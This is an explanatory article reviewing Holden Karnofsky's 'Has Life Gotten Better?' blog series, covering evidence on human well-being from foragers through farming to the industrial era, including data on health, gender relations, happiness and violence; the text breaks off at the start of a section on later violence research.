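# Holden Karnofsky's "Has Life Gotten Better?" series on long-run human well-being

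## What does the series ask, and what does it find for the last two centuries?

"Has Life Gotten Better?" is a series of eight posts that Holden Karnofsky wrote for his blog, Cold Takes, in October and November 2021. In it, he tries to estimate how the average person's quality of life has changed since the dawn of humanity. He concludes that life has improved enormously since about 1800, that it probably got worse when people took up farming some twelve thousand years ago, and that the evidence for the period in between shows no clear trend.

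Karnofsky, who is not a historian by trade, was co-chief executive in 2021 of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. He left that post in 2023 to work on AI strategy (Kris Yotam's wiki, *Holden Karnofsky*). In January 2025 he joined the AI company Anthropic, whose president, Daniela Amodei, is his wife (Mathews and Goldman 2025, *Fortune*). He works there on the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's commitments on managing the risks of advanced AI (Berkman Klein Center, *Holden Karnofsky*). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* credits him with leading the development of the policy's third version.

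The archive of Cold Takes gives the order in which the posts appeared:

- 5 October: *Has Life Gotten Better?*, the introduction, with a summary chart.
- 12 October: *Has life gotten better?: the post-industrial era*, on his method and the last two centuries. By "post-industrial" he means after the Industrial Revolution, so "industrial era" is the clearer name.
- 19 October: *Pre-agriculture gender relations seem bad*.
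- 26 October: *Was life better in hunter-gatherer times?*, which compares foragers, people who live from wild plants and animals, with people today.
- 2 November: *Unraveling the evidence about violence among very early humans*.
- 4 November: *Hunter-gatherer happiness*, a short follow-up.
- 16 November: *Falling everyday violence, bigger wars and atrocities*, on the last several centuries.
- 30 November: *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era? (Ehhhh)*, on the years from about 10,000 BCE to 1800.

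### Why start before 1700?

The claim that life is getting better was already familiar in 2021, largely through the psychologist Steven Pinker's book *Enlightenment Now*. Karnofsky accepts the claim for the period Pinker's data covers, but objects that most of the charts start too late. He wrote down the start date of every figure in the part of the book that argues for progress, and found that only 6 of the 73 start before 1700. Just one starts before 1300, and it plots gross world product, the size of the world economy, which doesn't directly measure how people lived. In a looser search of the website Our World in Data, he found six relevant series from before 1300 (though his list names seven) and eight more from before 1700. Several of the oldest, including child mortality and human height, look flat until 1700.

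Karnofsky asks whether life tends to improve as people accumulate knowledge and technique, or whether the last two centuries were a lucky and possibly unstable exception. He had just finished "The Most Important Century", a series on how AI might transform the future, and the answer affects how much good one should expect from further technology. Other writing on long-run well-being tends to cover about two hundred years. Our World in Data, in its history of global living conditions, says that thirty or fifty years are too few to see change, and then begins two centuries ago. Pinker's more recent essay in The Free Press goes back to medieval Christendom, mainly to rebut people who miss it. Both histories are useful against nostalgia, but they start too late to help with Karnofsky's question.

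### What counts as evidence, and what counts as better

Karnofsky found no academic review of how quality of life has changed over all of human history, so he assembled the evidence himself. He mostly used systematic data, in which someone has scored different periods on some measure using one consistent set of rules. That excludes diaries, historians' portraits of an age, and reasoning from how television or the internet makes people feel now. He thinks such material is so open to interpretation that readers will find their own worldview in it. He also thinks it would take years of study, perhaps a lifetime, to understand just one twenty-year period in one region well enough to compare it with the present. Other people can at least check work based on systematic data.

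The restriction has its own bias, because states tend to count the things they are trying to fix. Karnofsky partly concedes this in the last post. He notes that European homicide rates start falling as soon as the records begin, and guesses that whatever led people to record killings properly also led them to prevent some. If the same is true of other measures, the remaining charts will tend to show improvement.

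Karnofsky listed sixteen dimensions of well-being, drawing on Our World in Data, Pinker, Maslow's hierarchy of needs and his earlier reading of utopian fiction. He sorted them by how well anyone can measure them. Poverty, hunger, physical health and violence are the easiest. Eight more are measurable to some degree: mental health, addiction, discrimination, the treatment of children, use of time, self-assessed well-being, education, and friendship and community. He expected to find very little evidence on freedom, the quality of relationships, job satisfaction and a sense of meaning.

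Some readers objected that "better" should just mean happier, with more pleasure and less pain over an ordinary day. They thought a long list of dimensions invites a well-known error, which is to judge a life from outside by its most vivid moments and neglect how most of the hours are spent. For example, foragers may have spent few hours finding food and many in company, while a modern office worker is safe and well fed but rather lonely during the day.

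Karnofsky gives two reasons for not measuring well-being by happiness alone. The first is philosophical. Hedonists hold that well-being consists of feelings, desire theorists that it consists of getting what one wants, and objective-list theorists that some things, such as good relationships or understanding the world, are good for a person whether or not the person cares about them. He finds no single theory satisfactory and uses a mixture of them, which will not persuade a committed hedonist. The second reason, that there is almost no long-run data on happiness, is harder to dismiss. The earliest happiness series in his table begins in 1973 and covers Europe. Luke Muehlhauser, who had studied long-run well-being before him, found no usable long-run measure of happiness either.

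The warning about vivid moments also applies to the people who give it. Gathering berries may look delightful to someone who has spent twenty years at a desk largely because it would be a change. The objection still has some force, because anyone who cares only about felt experience has to use hunger, illness and bereavement as proxies for it. For most of the industrial era, the claim that people became happier is an inference from those proxies.

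### How the summary chart works

The introduction contains one chart of average quality of life over all of human history. Karnofsky first drew it with years on the horizontal axis, but this was useless because the time before farming took up nearly the whole width. He then replaced years with the cumulative number of people who had ever lived, so a century in which many people were born gets more room than a millennium in which few were.

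The vertical axis is mostly the logarithm of world income per person. With a logarithm, each doubling of income adds the same amount, so going from $400 to $800 a year counts for as much as going from $4,000 to $8,000. Income alone would show a slow climb from the beginning, and Karnofsky doubts that this is right. He suspects that nomadic life, in bands that moved when local food ran low, had less hierarchy and less slavery than the settled life that followed. So he added a bonus for it:

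score = ln(income per person × (4 × nomadic share + settled share))

Karnofsky assumes that 75% of people were nomadic before farming, the midpoint of a guess that runs from 50% to 100%, and he multiplies a nomad's income by four. He puts income in that era at $400 a year in 1990 dollars. The multiplier for the whole population is 4 × 0.75 + 0.25 = 3.25, which gives an effective income of $1,300 and a score of 7.17. After 10,000 BCE, he holds the number of nomads at 3 million and assumes that all population growth happens among settled people. The multiplier shrinks to about 1.24 by 1000 BCE and has almost no effect by 1 CE. The score falls to a low of 6.15 around 1000 CE, recovers to 6.58 by 1820, and reaches 9.14 in 2017.

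The fall at the start of farming comes entirely from the bonus, because recorded income rises slightly over that period, from $400 to $404 by 5000 BCE. The table below shows the effect of changing only the multiple. The figures are illustrative, and only the row with a multiple of 4 is Karnofsky's.

| Multiple for nomadic life | Effective income before farming | When the world average passes it |
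|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bonus) | $400 | Straight away, with no fall |
| 2 | $700 | Shortly before 1820 |
| 4 | $1,300 | About 1900 |
| 8 | $2,500 | Mid-1950s |
| 31 | $9,400 | Not by 2017 |

With Karnofsky's own figure for the forager bonus, which is a guess, the chart shows the average person of 1870 as worse off than the average forager. His uncertainty about the nomadic share matters much less. Moving it between 50% and 100% shifts the crossing point only from about 1880 to about 1915. The conclusion that life today is better than life before farming is more robust, since the bonus would have to be a multiple of roughly 31 to overturn it. But the chart is not evidence for that conclusion, because Karnofsky calls the bonus "somewhat arbitrary" and says he made sure it kept the forager era well below the present, which was already his view.

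The inputs are also rough. He took the income series from *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a study on the website of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). In describing its early data, the study quotes the demographic historians McEvedy and Jones, who admitted that their treatment of the earliest periods was hypothetical and said they had not pulled numbers out of the sky, "Well, not often." Economists still rely on McEvedy and Jones's 1978 atlas for ancient populations, a practice that the working paper *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* criticises.

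Karnofsky also had to correct the chart, which originally started 3 million years ago. He found an error that had made him underestimate how many people lived in any given period, especially the longest ones. With the error fixed, the time before farming would have held about 58% of everyone who ever lived and dominated the chart. He moved the start to 300,000 years ago, which lowers that share to about a third. The new chart looks different, though the scores are the same, and he admits that his original choice between the two dates was fairly arbitrary.

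The average score also doesn't account for population size. By Karnofsky's figures, the world's population grew from about 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 265 million in 1000 CE, while the average score fell by a full point. Someone who thinks that additional good lives make the world better could call that progress. The chart can't show whether it was, even though its horizontal axis counts people, because adding up lives requires a zero point, a level below which a life is not worth living. The logarithm of income has no meaningful zero point (its arithmetic zero falls at one dollar a year). This problem mostly disappears for the industrial era. Between 1820 and 2017 the population grew from about 1 billion to 7.5 billion and the average score rose, so the total rose too, provided that most of those lives were worth living.

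### The industrial era

For the last two centuries, where he didn't need the chart, Karnofsky went through every chart on Our World in Data and flagged those relevant to his sixteen dimensions. He then checked Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* for anything he had missed and added two more charts. He worked in that order because he sympathised with readers who might suspect Pinker of picking favourable data. Each year in the table is when the data series, or the trend in it, begins.

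| Dimension | Karnofsky's verdict | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Poverty | Consistent improvement | Down worldwide since 1820 |
| Hunger | Consistent improvement | Calorie supply up since 1800; famine deaths down since 1860; height up since 1896 |
| Physical health | Consistent improvement | Child mortality down since 1800; life expectancy up since 1870; but obesity up since 1975 |
| Education | Consistent improvement | Literacy up since 1800; basic education up since 1820 |
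| Violence | Improvement, with caveats | Western European homicide down since 1300; military spending roughly flat |
| Discrimination | Improvement | Girls' schooling relative to boys' up since 1870; gender pay gap down since 1970 |
| Treatment of children | Improvement, on spotty data | UK child labour down since 1860 |
| Use of time | Improvement, on spotty data | Working hours down since 1870 in richer countries |
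| Self-assessed well-being | Improvement, on spotty data | European life satisfaction up since 1973 |
| Freedom | Improvement, on spotty data | Democracies up since 1900; human rights scores up since 1946 |
| Friendship and community | Slight improvement, or no worsening | Loneliness in US high schools down since 1977 |
| Mental health | Mostly flat | Suicide since 1950; depression and anxiety since 1990 |
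| Addiction | Worse | Deaths from substance use disorders up since 1990; US overdose deaths up since 1999 |
| Romantic relationships | Unknown | US marriage rates down since 1920 |
| Job satisfaction | Unknown | No good series |
| Meaning and fulfilment | Unknown | No good series |

The four strongest conclusions are about dimensions with data going back to around 1800. For the others, the data cover shorter periods and fewer countries, and some span only a generation or two. The evidence that life has improved since 1800 is therefore very strong for physical well-being and schooling, but rather thin for mental well-being and social life.

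Karnofsky fills some of the gaps by comparing rich and poor countries, on the assumption that the world as a whole is becoming more like its richer part. This method is reasonable for child mortality but less reliable for other measures. For example, his own table shows that the gender pay gap has narrowed over time but is wider in richer countries.

Data from 2025 support two of the trends Karnofsky relied on. Our World in Data reports that average life expectancy is between 75 and 80 years on every inhabited continent except Africa, where it is 64 but has risen by almost two decades since 1974. People in richer countries also still report higher life satisfaction, though comparing countries at one moment gives weaker evidence about history than tracking them over a long period.

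Hunger and poverty are more contentious, and critics of the post thought "consistent improvement" was far too generous. About 85% of the world's people live on less than $30 a day, and in most countries that share has hardly changed since 1981. In many places in Africa and Southeast Asia, adults born in the 1980s and 1990s are shorter than those born ten or twenty years earlier, which suggests they ate worse as children. Armed conflicts that involve no government have become much more common since 2010. The places with the least progress also tend to have the fastest-growing populations, so they count for more in the world average every year.

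Much of this is compatible with what Karnofsky wrote. His poverty row concerns living near or below subsistence, and Our World in Data explains that the United Nations deliberately uses a very low line for extreme poverty to draw attention to the very poorest. The number of people below such a line has fallen greatly since 1981, even though most of the world remains poor by rich-country standards. A setback over twenty years also doesn't cancel a gain over two hundred. But the critics are right about the word "consistent". A rising world average for height can hide whole populations that are getting shorter, and the outlook for food in the poorest regions isn't reassuring. Yields of several staple crops in sub-Saharan Africa, where hunger rates are highest, have grown by less than half in sixty years. Karnofsky had marked his verdict on conflict as provisional, and he returned to it in two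 later posts.

Karnofsky has no data on relationships, work and meaning, but he guesses that they have improved too, at least in richer countries, because people can now search for a partner, a job or a cause that suits them, while their ancestors had little choice. He acknowledges the theory that too much choice makes people miserable, but thinks this harm is unlikely to outweigh the benefit for people who started with hardly any choice. He attributes most talk of modern alienation to a tendency to idealize the past, and cites flat suicide rates in support.

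This is the weakest part of the post. Suicide is rare and has many causes, so its rate could hold steady even if ordinary people came to find their lives much more or less meaningful. His broader argument, that nearly everything measurable has improved or held steady, depends on unmeasured things behaving like measured ones. They may not, if people measure what they are already working to improve. He put "Unknown" in his own table, and that is the better verdict.

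### Animals

The discussion so far covers only humans. Karnofsky says in both of the first two posts that a chart of average animal quality of life would probably look very different because of factory farming, which he calls "a massive negative development" of the 20th and 21st centuries. He left animals out of the summary chart because he found the combined picture too hard to judge.

Our World in Data reports that livestock numbers have surged since the UN Food and Agriculture Organization began tracking them in 1961, and that recent estimates put most of the world's farmed animals on factory farms. In the United States, where the data are better, the share is 99%. The same growth in wealth that raised calorie supply and human height also paid for much of this expansion. How far the harm to animals offsets the human gains depends on how much a hen's suffering counts against a child's survival,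 which is a moral judgment that data can't settle. A reader who gives farmed animals even a modest weight could agree with every row of Karnofsky's table and still think that the world as a whole has become worse since 1961.

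## Was life better before farming, and did farming make it worse?

The gains since 1800 could be a recovery from an earlier decline, if people lived well before farming and badly after it. In *Was life better in hunter-gatherer times?*, Karnofsky rejects what he calls the "pre-agriculture Eden" hypothesis, that life before farming was better than life in rich countries today. He does think foragers probably lived better than the first farmers, which is a weaker claim but harder to support.

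The best-known defence of forager life came from the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins, who in 1966 described foragers as the "original affluent society". He argued that they worked far fewer hours than people in industrial societies, still ate well, and were affluent in the sense that they wanted very little. Supporters often add that people today may still be adapted to forager life. Humans lived in small mobile bands for most of their history, and those who coped well with that life left the most descendants. The ten thousand years since farming began is a short time for natural selection.

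Karnofsky replies that an animal can be adapted to its environment without thriving in it, because natural selection favors reproduction, and an animal can reproduce very successfully while hungry, diseased and violent. He adds that modern people live in many different ways, so a problem found in nearly all modern societies probably comes with being human. This second reply is less convincing because, as he admits, nearly all modern societies differ from forager bands in some of the same ways. He still considers the hypothesis plausible enough to check against the facts.

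### What modern foragers and skeletons can show

Nobody can survey people who lived before 10,000 BCE, so Karnofsky relies on skeletons and on anthropologists' observations of modern foragers.

Modern foragers may not represent earlier ones well. Steven Pinker, whom Karnofsky quotes, points out that they survive in remote places nobody else wanted, while earlier foragers also lived in valleys full of fish and game. Many of today's foragers no longer live mainly by foraging. In Nautilus' *A Viral Twitter Thread Reawakens the Dark History of Anthropology*, the evolutionary anthropologist Dorsa Amir reports that only about 15% of the Hadza, a much-studied people of northern Tanzania, rely on hunting and gathering. Poor land would make modern foragers look worse off than their ancestors, while access to a clinic or a neighbour's maize would make them look better off.

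Skeletons come from the right period, but there are few of them and they give strange results. The anthropologists Michael Gurven and Hillard Kaplan noted in 2007 that the prehistoric samples imply a death rate at age 45 more than seven times that of modern foragers. They thought this was so unlikely that they concluded the samples or the methods of estimating age must be biased.

### Food, health and work

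Karnofsky takes most of his figures from *The Lifeways of Hunter-Gatherers*, a survey by the anthropologist Robert Kelly. Modern foragers are short, which suggests that they ate poorly as young children. In six of the seven societies with figures for men, the average is under 5 feet 3 inches, against 5 feet 9 for American men. The average for women is under 5 feet in six of seven. Ancestry affects height too, so the gap can't all be due to hunger. The archaeological evidence is less clear than the modern figures. In a footnote, Karnofsky gives one estimate that men among the first modern humans in Europe were about 174 cm (5 feet 8½ inches) tall, close to the American average.

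The figures for child deaths are much harder to dispute. In Kelly's societies, about 20% of children died before age 1 and 35% before age 15. (Karnofsky's summary table gives the second figure as deaths before age 10, but his text and the data behind it use 15.) Anthony Volk and Jeremy Atkinson, whose 2012 study also covers modern foragers, found 26.8% before age 1 and 48.8% before age 15. No country today loses more than 15% of its children before age 15, and rich countries lose under 1%.

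Karnofsky also cites a study of Neanderthal remains as implying that 68% died before age 15, but that figure includes deaths up to age 20. Neanderthals are a doubtful guide to *Homo sapiens* anyway.

Foragers who survived childhood also had fewer years ahead of them than people do now. Gurven and Kaplan estimated life expectancy at each age and found that modern foragers resembled Swedes of the 1750s, whose life expectancy at birth was around 35. Karnofsky guesses that disease explains most of the gap with today, and a count of deaths among the Aka of the Central African Republic supports this. According to *Evidence for an emotional adaptive function of dreams*, infections and parasites caused 22% of the 669 Aka deaths, and diarrhoea another 21%. Foragers may well have had less obesity and heart disease, but Karnofsky would still prefer the set of diseases that kills fewer people early.

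Sahlins's claim about leisure has held up badly in its original form. It drew on Richard Lee's estimate that the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari (also known as the !Kung) worked 12 to 19 hours a week, but that estimate counted only time spent finding food in the bush. Adding cooking, toolmaking, firewood, water and childcare brings the total to well over 40 hours. One of Sahlins's Australian datasets covered nine adults without dependents for a few days. The Ache of Paraguay worked nearly 70 hours a week. Nautilus cites a 2019 study that found people in non-industrial societies worked 46 to 54 hours a week.

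A more modest version of the claim could still be true. Ross Sackett's 1996 review of time-use studies found that adults in foraging and simple gardening societies worked about 6.5 hours a day, against 8.8 in farming and industrial ones. Over seven days that is about 45 hours, roughly the bottom of the range in the 2019 study. A fair comparison also has to count an office worker's cooking and childcare. Karnofsky left the dispute unresolved because extra leisure wouldn't persuade him that people who lost a third of their children lived in Eden. That is a reasonable argument against Eden, but it doesn't help much in comparing foragers with early farmers, who also lost many children.

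### Were men and women equal?

*Pre-agriculture gender relations seem bad* reports that the best systematic evidence Karnofsky could find points against gender equality among foragers, although Google and Wikipedia had given him the impression that experts considered foragers highly egalitarian. In 1986, Brian Hayden and three colleagues scored 33 forager societies on 13 properties. Women apparently had no possibility of becoming leaders in 25 of the societies, and they had little or no voice in the band's affairs in 19. Only six societies had neither restriction. Four of those six barred women from hunting, excluded them from rituals or considered them inferior, which leaves the Mara and the Agta as the best candidates for equality.

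He also followed Wikipedia's citations and found sources whose details fit poorly with their broad statements. For example, one anthropologist wrote that a Mbuti woman is in no way a man's social inferior, but also that among the Mbuti "a certain amount of wife-beating is considered good".

Some readers replied that scholars seldom make the claim Karnofsky was refuting, that foragers were equal, as opposed to more equal than the farmers who followed them. This is a good point, and Karnofsky himself thinks that foragers lived better than early farmers. But he wasn't attacking a straw man, since the Wikipedia entry described women in nearly all African forager societies as "roughly as influential and powerful as men".

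Since 2021, the argument has been about hunting. Anderson, Chilczuk and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Myth of Man the Hunter* that women hunted in 50 of 63 foraging societies, or 79%. They had started with 391 societies and kept those with explicit information about who hunted. If women hunted in none of the other 328, the share would be 13%, so the estimate depends heavily on whether the 63 are typical.

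*Debunking a debunking*, a critique on anthropologist Vivek Venkataraman's website, argues that they are not, because the method favoured societies with reports of female hunters. The explanation in the *Correction* by Anderson, Chilczuk and colleagues (2024) rather supports this. They counted a society as one where women hunt if they had evidence that women killed animals for meat. To count it as one where only men hunt, they also needed a clear account of what the women did instead. Their list also appears to count one people twice, as the !Kung San and the Ju/'hoansi.

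Hoffman, Farquharson and Venkataraman cite an earlier estimate of 13 societies out of 179, or 7.3%. The 7% and 79% figures differ partly because of how women's hunting is defined. In *Female foragers sometimes hunt, yet gendered divisions of labor are real*, Venkataraman, Hoffman and colleagues (2024) object to classifying women's hunting as yes or no with a very low bar for yes. Among the Tiwi of Australia, women regularly hunted small animals while men hunted the large ones, and Anderson and colleagues count that as a yes. They also count the Ju/'hoansi, whose women help to track game, though Hayden's table lists them as having a taboo on women hunting.

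Karnofsky was dismissive of a related find, a young woman buried about 9,000 years ago at Wilamaya Patjxa in Peru with what looked like a big-game hunting kit. The evidence about her is now better. *Lithic usewear confirms the function of Wilamaya Patjxa projectile points* describes wear from throwing and cutting on the stone points buried with her and with a man at the site, and concludes that both people probably hunted large mammals. But Karnofsky's main objection still applies, that women can hunt without having any say in who leads the band or whom they marry.

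### Were foragers happier?

Better evidence on happiness could matter more than all of this, but in 2021 there was only one survey. In *Subjective Happiness Among Polish and Hadza People*, Frackowiak, Oleszkiewicz and colleagues (2020) asked 145 Hadza and 156 Poles four questions. The Hadza averaged 5.83 on a seven-point scale, far above the Poles. They also scored higher than twelve other populations from earlier studies, though only slightly above Mexico (5.68) and the United States (5.62).

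A reader sent the survey to Karnofsky, who responded in Cold Takes' *Hunter-gatherer happiness* with four doubts:

- It was a single study of a single society, and striking results often shrink when others repeat the work.
- The Hadza may have understood the questions, or their role as participants, differently.
- People in richer countries usually report more happiness, and he knew of no very plausible reason why foragers should be an exception.
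- A score of 5.83 out of 7 just seemed too high.

The best-supported worry is that the Hadza may have understood the questions differently. Frackowiak and colleagues found that the four questions worked only partly the same way in both groups. They had to let one question relate differently to happiness in each group, and another have a different baseline. They also recruited by snowball sampling, in which participants lead researchers to further participants, so the sample may not represent the Hadza as a whole. The high score is a much weaker reason for doubt, because Americans came within 0.21 points of it. The pattern among richer countries is real, but it comes from surveys that include hardly any foragers.

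Karnofsky wanted dozens more studies, across a number of forager societies and using a variety of methods. Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues published the largest survey since then, *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (2024). They asked 2,966 people at 19 sites to rate their satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10. The average was 6.8, though most of the 19 sites had estimated incomes under $1,000 a year per person, and four sites averaged above 8. In the Gallup World Poll, by contrast, no country with income per person below $4,500 averaged more than 5.5.

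Part of that gap comes from the wording. Gallup asks people to place their lives on a ladder from worst possible to best possible, and in recent surveys of the same countries that question gave scores about a point lower. The bigger problem is that the people surveyed were mostly farmers, herders and fishers. Galbraith and colleagues only sampled villages with more than 20 households, which excluded nomadic bands, and the happiest group they found were farmers in Guatemala. The survey is good evidence that people can be satisfied with very little money, but it isn't evidence that life was idyllic before farming, and it fits poorly with the idea that farming ruined human happiness.

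Two other papers study peoples whose way of life is closer to foraging. For *Happy just because* (2021), Reyes-García, Gallois and colleagues interviewed 474 adults among the Baka of Cameroon, the Punan of Borneo and the Tsimane' of Bolivia, and found satisfaction only slightly above neutral. Gurven, Buoro and colleagues reanalysed nearly the same sample in *Subjective well-being across the life course among non-industrialized populations* (2024). All three peoples now live largely in settled villages.

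The last column of this table converts each score to a scale from 0 to 10. The conversion is only illustrative, because the questions differed.

| Group | Way of life | Average score | On a 0–10 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadza | Foraging camps | 5.83 (1–7) | 8.1 |
| United States, adults in one city | Industrial | 5.62 (1–7) | 7.7 |
| Baka | Settled, foraging and farming | 3.8 (1–5) | 7.0 |
| 19 small-scale sites | Mostly farming, herding and fishing | 6.8 (0–10) | 6.8 |
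| Tsimane' | Settled, farming with some foraging | 3.4 (1–5) | 6.0 |
| Punan | Settled, foraging and wage work | 3.2 (1–5) | 5.5 |

These surveys only partly answer Karnofsky's call. They add many people and places, but the Hadza are still the only group in them that lives mainly as mobile foragers. Karnofsky was also optimistic in thinking that such studies looked fairly straightforward to run. *Evolutionary research on mental health in non-industrialized contexts* (Hunt, Ready and Jaeggi, 2026) describes an attempt to adapt more than 400 questionnaire items on personality and mental health for the Tsimane'. About three quarters of the items were redundant, irrelevant to Tsimane' life or open to misunderstanding.

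Basilico (2026), in *Gatherer ancestry associated with national happiness*, took a less direct approach and found that people in countries with more ancestry from gathering societies report more happiness. But such ancestry averages 0.048% of a country's population, about one person in 2,000, and he warns against treating this link as causal.

Gurven and colleagues found that among the Baka, Punan and Tsimane', days too sick to work lowered satisfaction more strongly and consistently than anything else they measured. This does give some support to Karnofsky's use of health as a stand-in for happiness, at least within a society.

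### Did farming make life worse?

Karnofsky's case against farming is mainly about the kind of society that came with it. Nomadic foragers tend to have no permanent chiefs. Someone may lead a rabbit hunt, but their authority ends with the hunt. Settled societies tend to have formal rank and leaders with lasting power, perhaps because people can accumulate wealth more easily when they don't move every few months. Among foragers, he found mentions of slavery only in settled societies, chiefly on the Northwest Coast of North America, and most early farming states seem to have had slavery. He suspects that settled people were also more likely to die by violence. Farming lets people stay in one place and feeds far more of them, so it would have turned settled, unequal societies from a minority into the norm.

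Karnofsky found no clear early benefit for the average person to offset these drawbacks. Child mortality looks similar among modern foragers and in later farming societies. He puts men's height at 160 to 168 cm before farming and 164 to 169 cm among later Europeans.

He holds this view with low confidence, and that seems right. The height range omits the 174 cm estimate in his own footnote. In the same source, European men shrank to about 164 cm before farming arrived and reached about 167 cm by the Bronze Age, so the large fall happened among foragers. People on the Northwest Coast had slavery and rank without farming, which suggests that settlement and stored food matter more than crops. Ancient Egypt arose some seven thousand years after farming began, so slavery there is weak evidence about the first villages.

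Life expectancy data could support either answer. Modern foragers live about 35 years on average, and the world average in 1810 was about 29, which looks like a decline. But estimates from skeletons put prehistoric life expectancy closer to 20, which would make 29 an improvement.

### From the first farms to 1800

Karnofsky calls the time between the rise of farming and about 1300 CE the "mystery period". Researchers can learn about earlier times from modern foragers and skeletons, and from 1300 a few European countries kept court records good enough to count homicides. For the period in between, he found very little beyond data on child mortality from around 400 BCE and European heights from around the year zero, both of which stay flat. According to several papers on ancient Rome, life expectancy there was probably between 20 and 30, and not much more can be said.

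People did grow richer in some sense. The historian Ian Morris describes bigger houses, better plumbing and many more mass-produced goods around the Roman Mediterranean, though much of this disappeared after about 200 CE. He cites one rubbish heap in Rome that contains the remains of 25 million pots. But Roman men may have averaged under 165 cm, and most Romans seem to have eaten less meat than foragers do. Karnofsky thinks higher incomes probably did people some good, but he finds it quite plausible that they became richer and more powerful without becoming better off.

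In the data Karnofsky uses, average income showed no net growth in the fifteen centuries before 1000, then rose by about 20% between 1000 and 1300 and by roughly another 20% between 1300 and 1700. Growth was still slow, at under 0.05% a year from 1300 to 1700. He guesses that most of the improvement in health and nutrition before the Industrial Revolution happened after 1300.

Luke Muehlhauser covered much of the same material in his 2017 study of the Industrial Revolution. He charted six measures over several thousand years: life expectancy, income per person, extreme poverty, energy use, the capacity to make war, and the share of people living in democracies. All six stay almost flat until the 19th century and then change dramatically. He concluded that life was awful by modern standards until industry transformed it. Karnofsky agrees about this pattern, but Muehlhauser's charts begin too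 late to show whether anything got worse when farming started.

Muehlhauser and Karnofsky also disagree about incomes from 1000 to 1300, which fall in Muehlhauser's estimates but grow by 20% in Karnofsky's series. If two careful readers of the literature can disagree about whether incomes rose or fell in a period that recent, small changes in earlier periods deserve little weight. Muehlhauser also guesses that slavery was fairly rare when recorded history began and grew until about 500 CE. If so, much of the harm that Karnofsky associates with farming came thousands of years after farming began.

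### What would change his mind

Karnofsky says he could easily change his mind "pretty quickly and dramatically", and he lists the findings that might do it:

- If he came to trust the very low estimates of prehistoric life expectancy, he might conclude that health has improved slowly through nearly all of history. He would then expect more good from further technology.
- If settled societies turned out to be common before farming, the distant past would look worse, and steady progress would again look more likely.
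- If new data, for example on happiness, showed that foragers lived better than people do now, he could conclude that science and technology have done more harm than good overall.
- Better figures on slavery and discrimination could replace his simple story with a much more erratic one.

The happiness question is the most urgent, because researchers can keep excavating skeletons but may soon have no foragers to interview. Frackowiak and colleagues put the whole Hadza population at about 1,200. If only 15% of them still live by hunting and gathering, that is fewer than 200 people.

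## Has violence declined over the long run?

Karnofsky relies heavily on data about violence because it is one of the few parts of life for which researchers have numbers from both foragers and modern states. Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the best-known account of those numbers, argues that violence has declined over thousands of years, and that people in stateless societies killed each other at far higher rates than people in modern countries, even counting the world wars. Several anthropologists, including Richard Lee and Douglas Fry, reject this picture of early humans. They think nomadic bands seldom went to war, and that warfare became common only after people settled and had stores of food to fight over.

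### What Pinker and his critics compare

Lee mainly objects to Pinker's sample. Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *Unraveling the evidence about violence among very early humans* quotes Lee's review of 27 non-state societies from one of Pinker's charts. Twelve were farming peoples in or near New Guinea, and five were Californian or Plains Indians. By Lee's count, only five of the 27 even remotely resembled nomadic foragers.

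Karnofsky thinks the two sides are mostly answering different questions. Pinker compares societies without a state to societies with one because he is testing Thomas Hobbes's theory that a strong government (the "Leviathan") reduces violence. His critics focus on nomadic foragers because they believe most people lived that way for most of human history. Both sides could be partly right. If nomads were moderately violent, settled villagers very violent and modern states fairly peaceful, then violence rose, as the critics say, before the fall that Pinker describes.

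Karnofsky also doubts that Pinker's data show how the first states affected violence. All but one of the state societies in the data date from 1600 or later, thousands of years after states appeared. The exception is Central Mexico from 1419 to 1519, where the rate of violent death was about as high as in the non-state societies. Pinker does cite one closer comparison, a study of 900 Native American skeletons from before Columbus, in which 13.4% of foragers and 2.7% of city dwellers had signs of violent injury. Karnofsky is wary of relying on a single study, and notes that fewer than 10% of the world's people lived in cities at almost any time before 1800.

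### Three forager societies

Karnofsky uses the violent death rate, the number of people per 100,000 who die by violence each year. Many older sources instead give the share of all deaths that are violent, which can be misleading because it also depends on how many people die of other causes. Suppose violence causes 10% of deaths in two societies, with life expectancies of 30 and 100 years. If their populations are stable, about 3,300 people per 100,000 die each year in the first and 1,000 in the second, so the violent death rates are about 330 and 100.

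Our World in Data lists rates of violent death for 30 non-state societies, with a median of 420 per 100,000 people per year. Karnofsky could identify only three of the 30 as nomadic foragers: the Murngin (330) and the Tiwi (160), both of northern Australia, and the !Kung (42). For today's world he gives a low figure of 7.4, which covers homicide, armed conflict and terrorism, and a high figure of 35.4, which adds executions, poisonings, suicides and road deaths. The forager figures seem to cover mainly homicides and battle deaths, so the low figure is probably the fairer comparison. By that measure, even the !Kung were nearly six times as likely to die by violence as people are now.

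These data are very thin. The Tiwi rate comes from a statement that feuding killed at least sixteen men aged 25 to 45 in the decade from 1893 to 1903. In a population of about 1,000, sixteen deaths in ten years would give a rate of 160 per 100,000 people per year, but Karnofsky couldn't find out how anyone had calculated the rate. He also worries that the ethnographer chose an unusually violent decade. On the other hand, the count leaves out women, children and men of other ages.

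The other two rates are no more reliable. W. Lloyd Warner, who studied the Murngin, counted 100 deaths in warfare over 20 years, then doubled the number because he was sure he had missed some. If the rate of 330 uses his doubled figure, the deaths he counted would give a rate of 165. Among the !Kung, Lee documented 22 killings, and about half involved two notoriously violent men or resulted from their actions. Without those two men, the !Kung rate might have been closer to 20.

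Karnofsky found problems in the reference works too, including four apparent errors in an eight-row table by the economist Samuel Bowles.

From this evidence Karnofsky guesses, with low confidence, that violent death rates roughly doubled when people moved from nomadic to settled life. The median rate for all 30 societies is 2.6 times the median for the three nomadic ones. When he compares shares of deaths instead, he gets about 15% against 7.2%. But many of the other 27 societies farmed as well as settled, so we can't tell from the gap which of the two made the difference.

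### Does later research support the rise?

Thomson and Halstead's *How violent was the pre-agricultural world?* is the most thorough attempt since then to answer the critics' question. Karnofsky, Pinker and Fry all commented on it or helped with its sources. The report uses two kinds of evidence.

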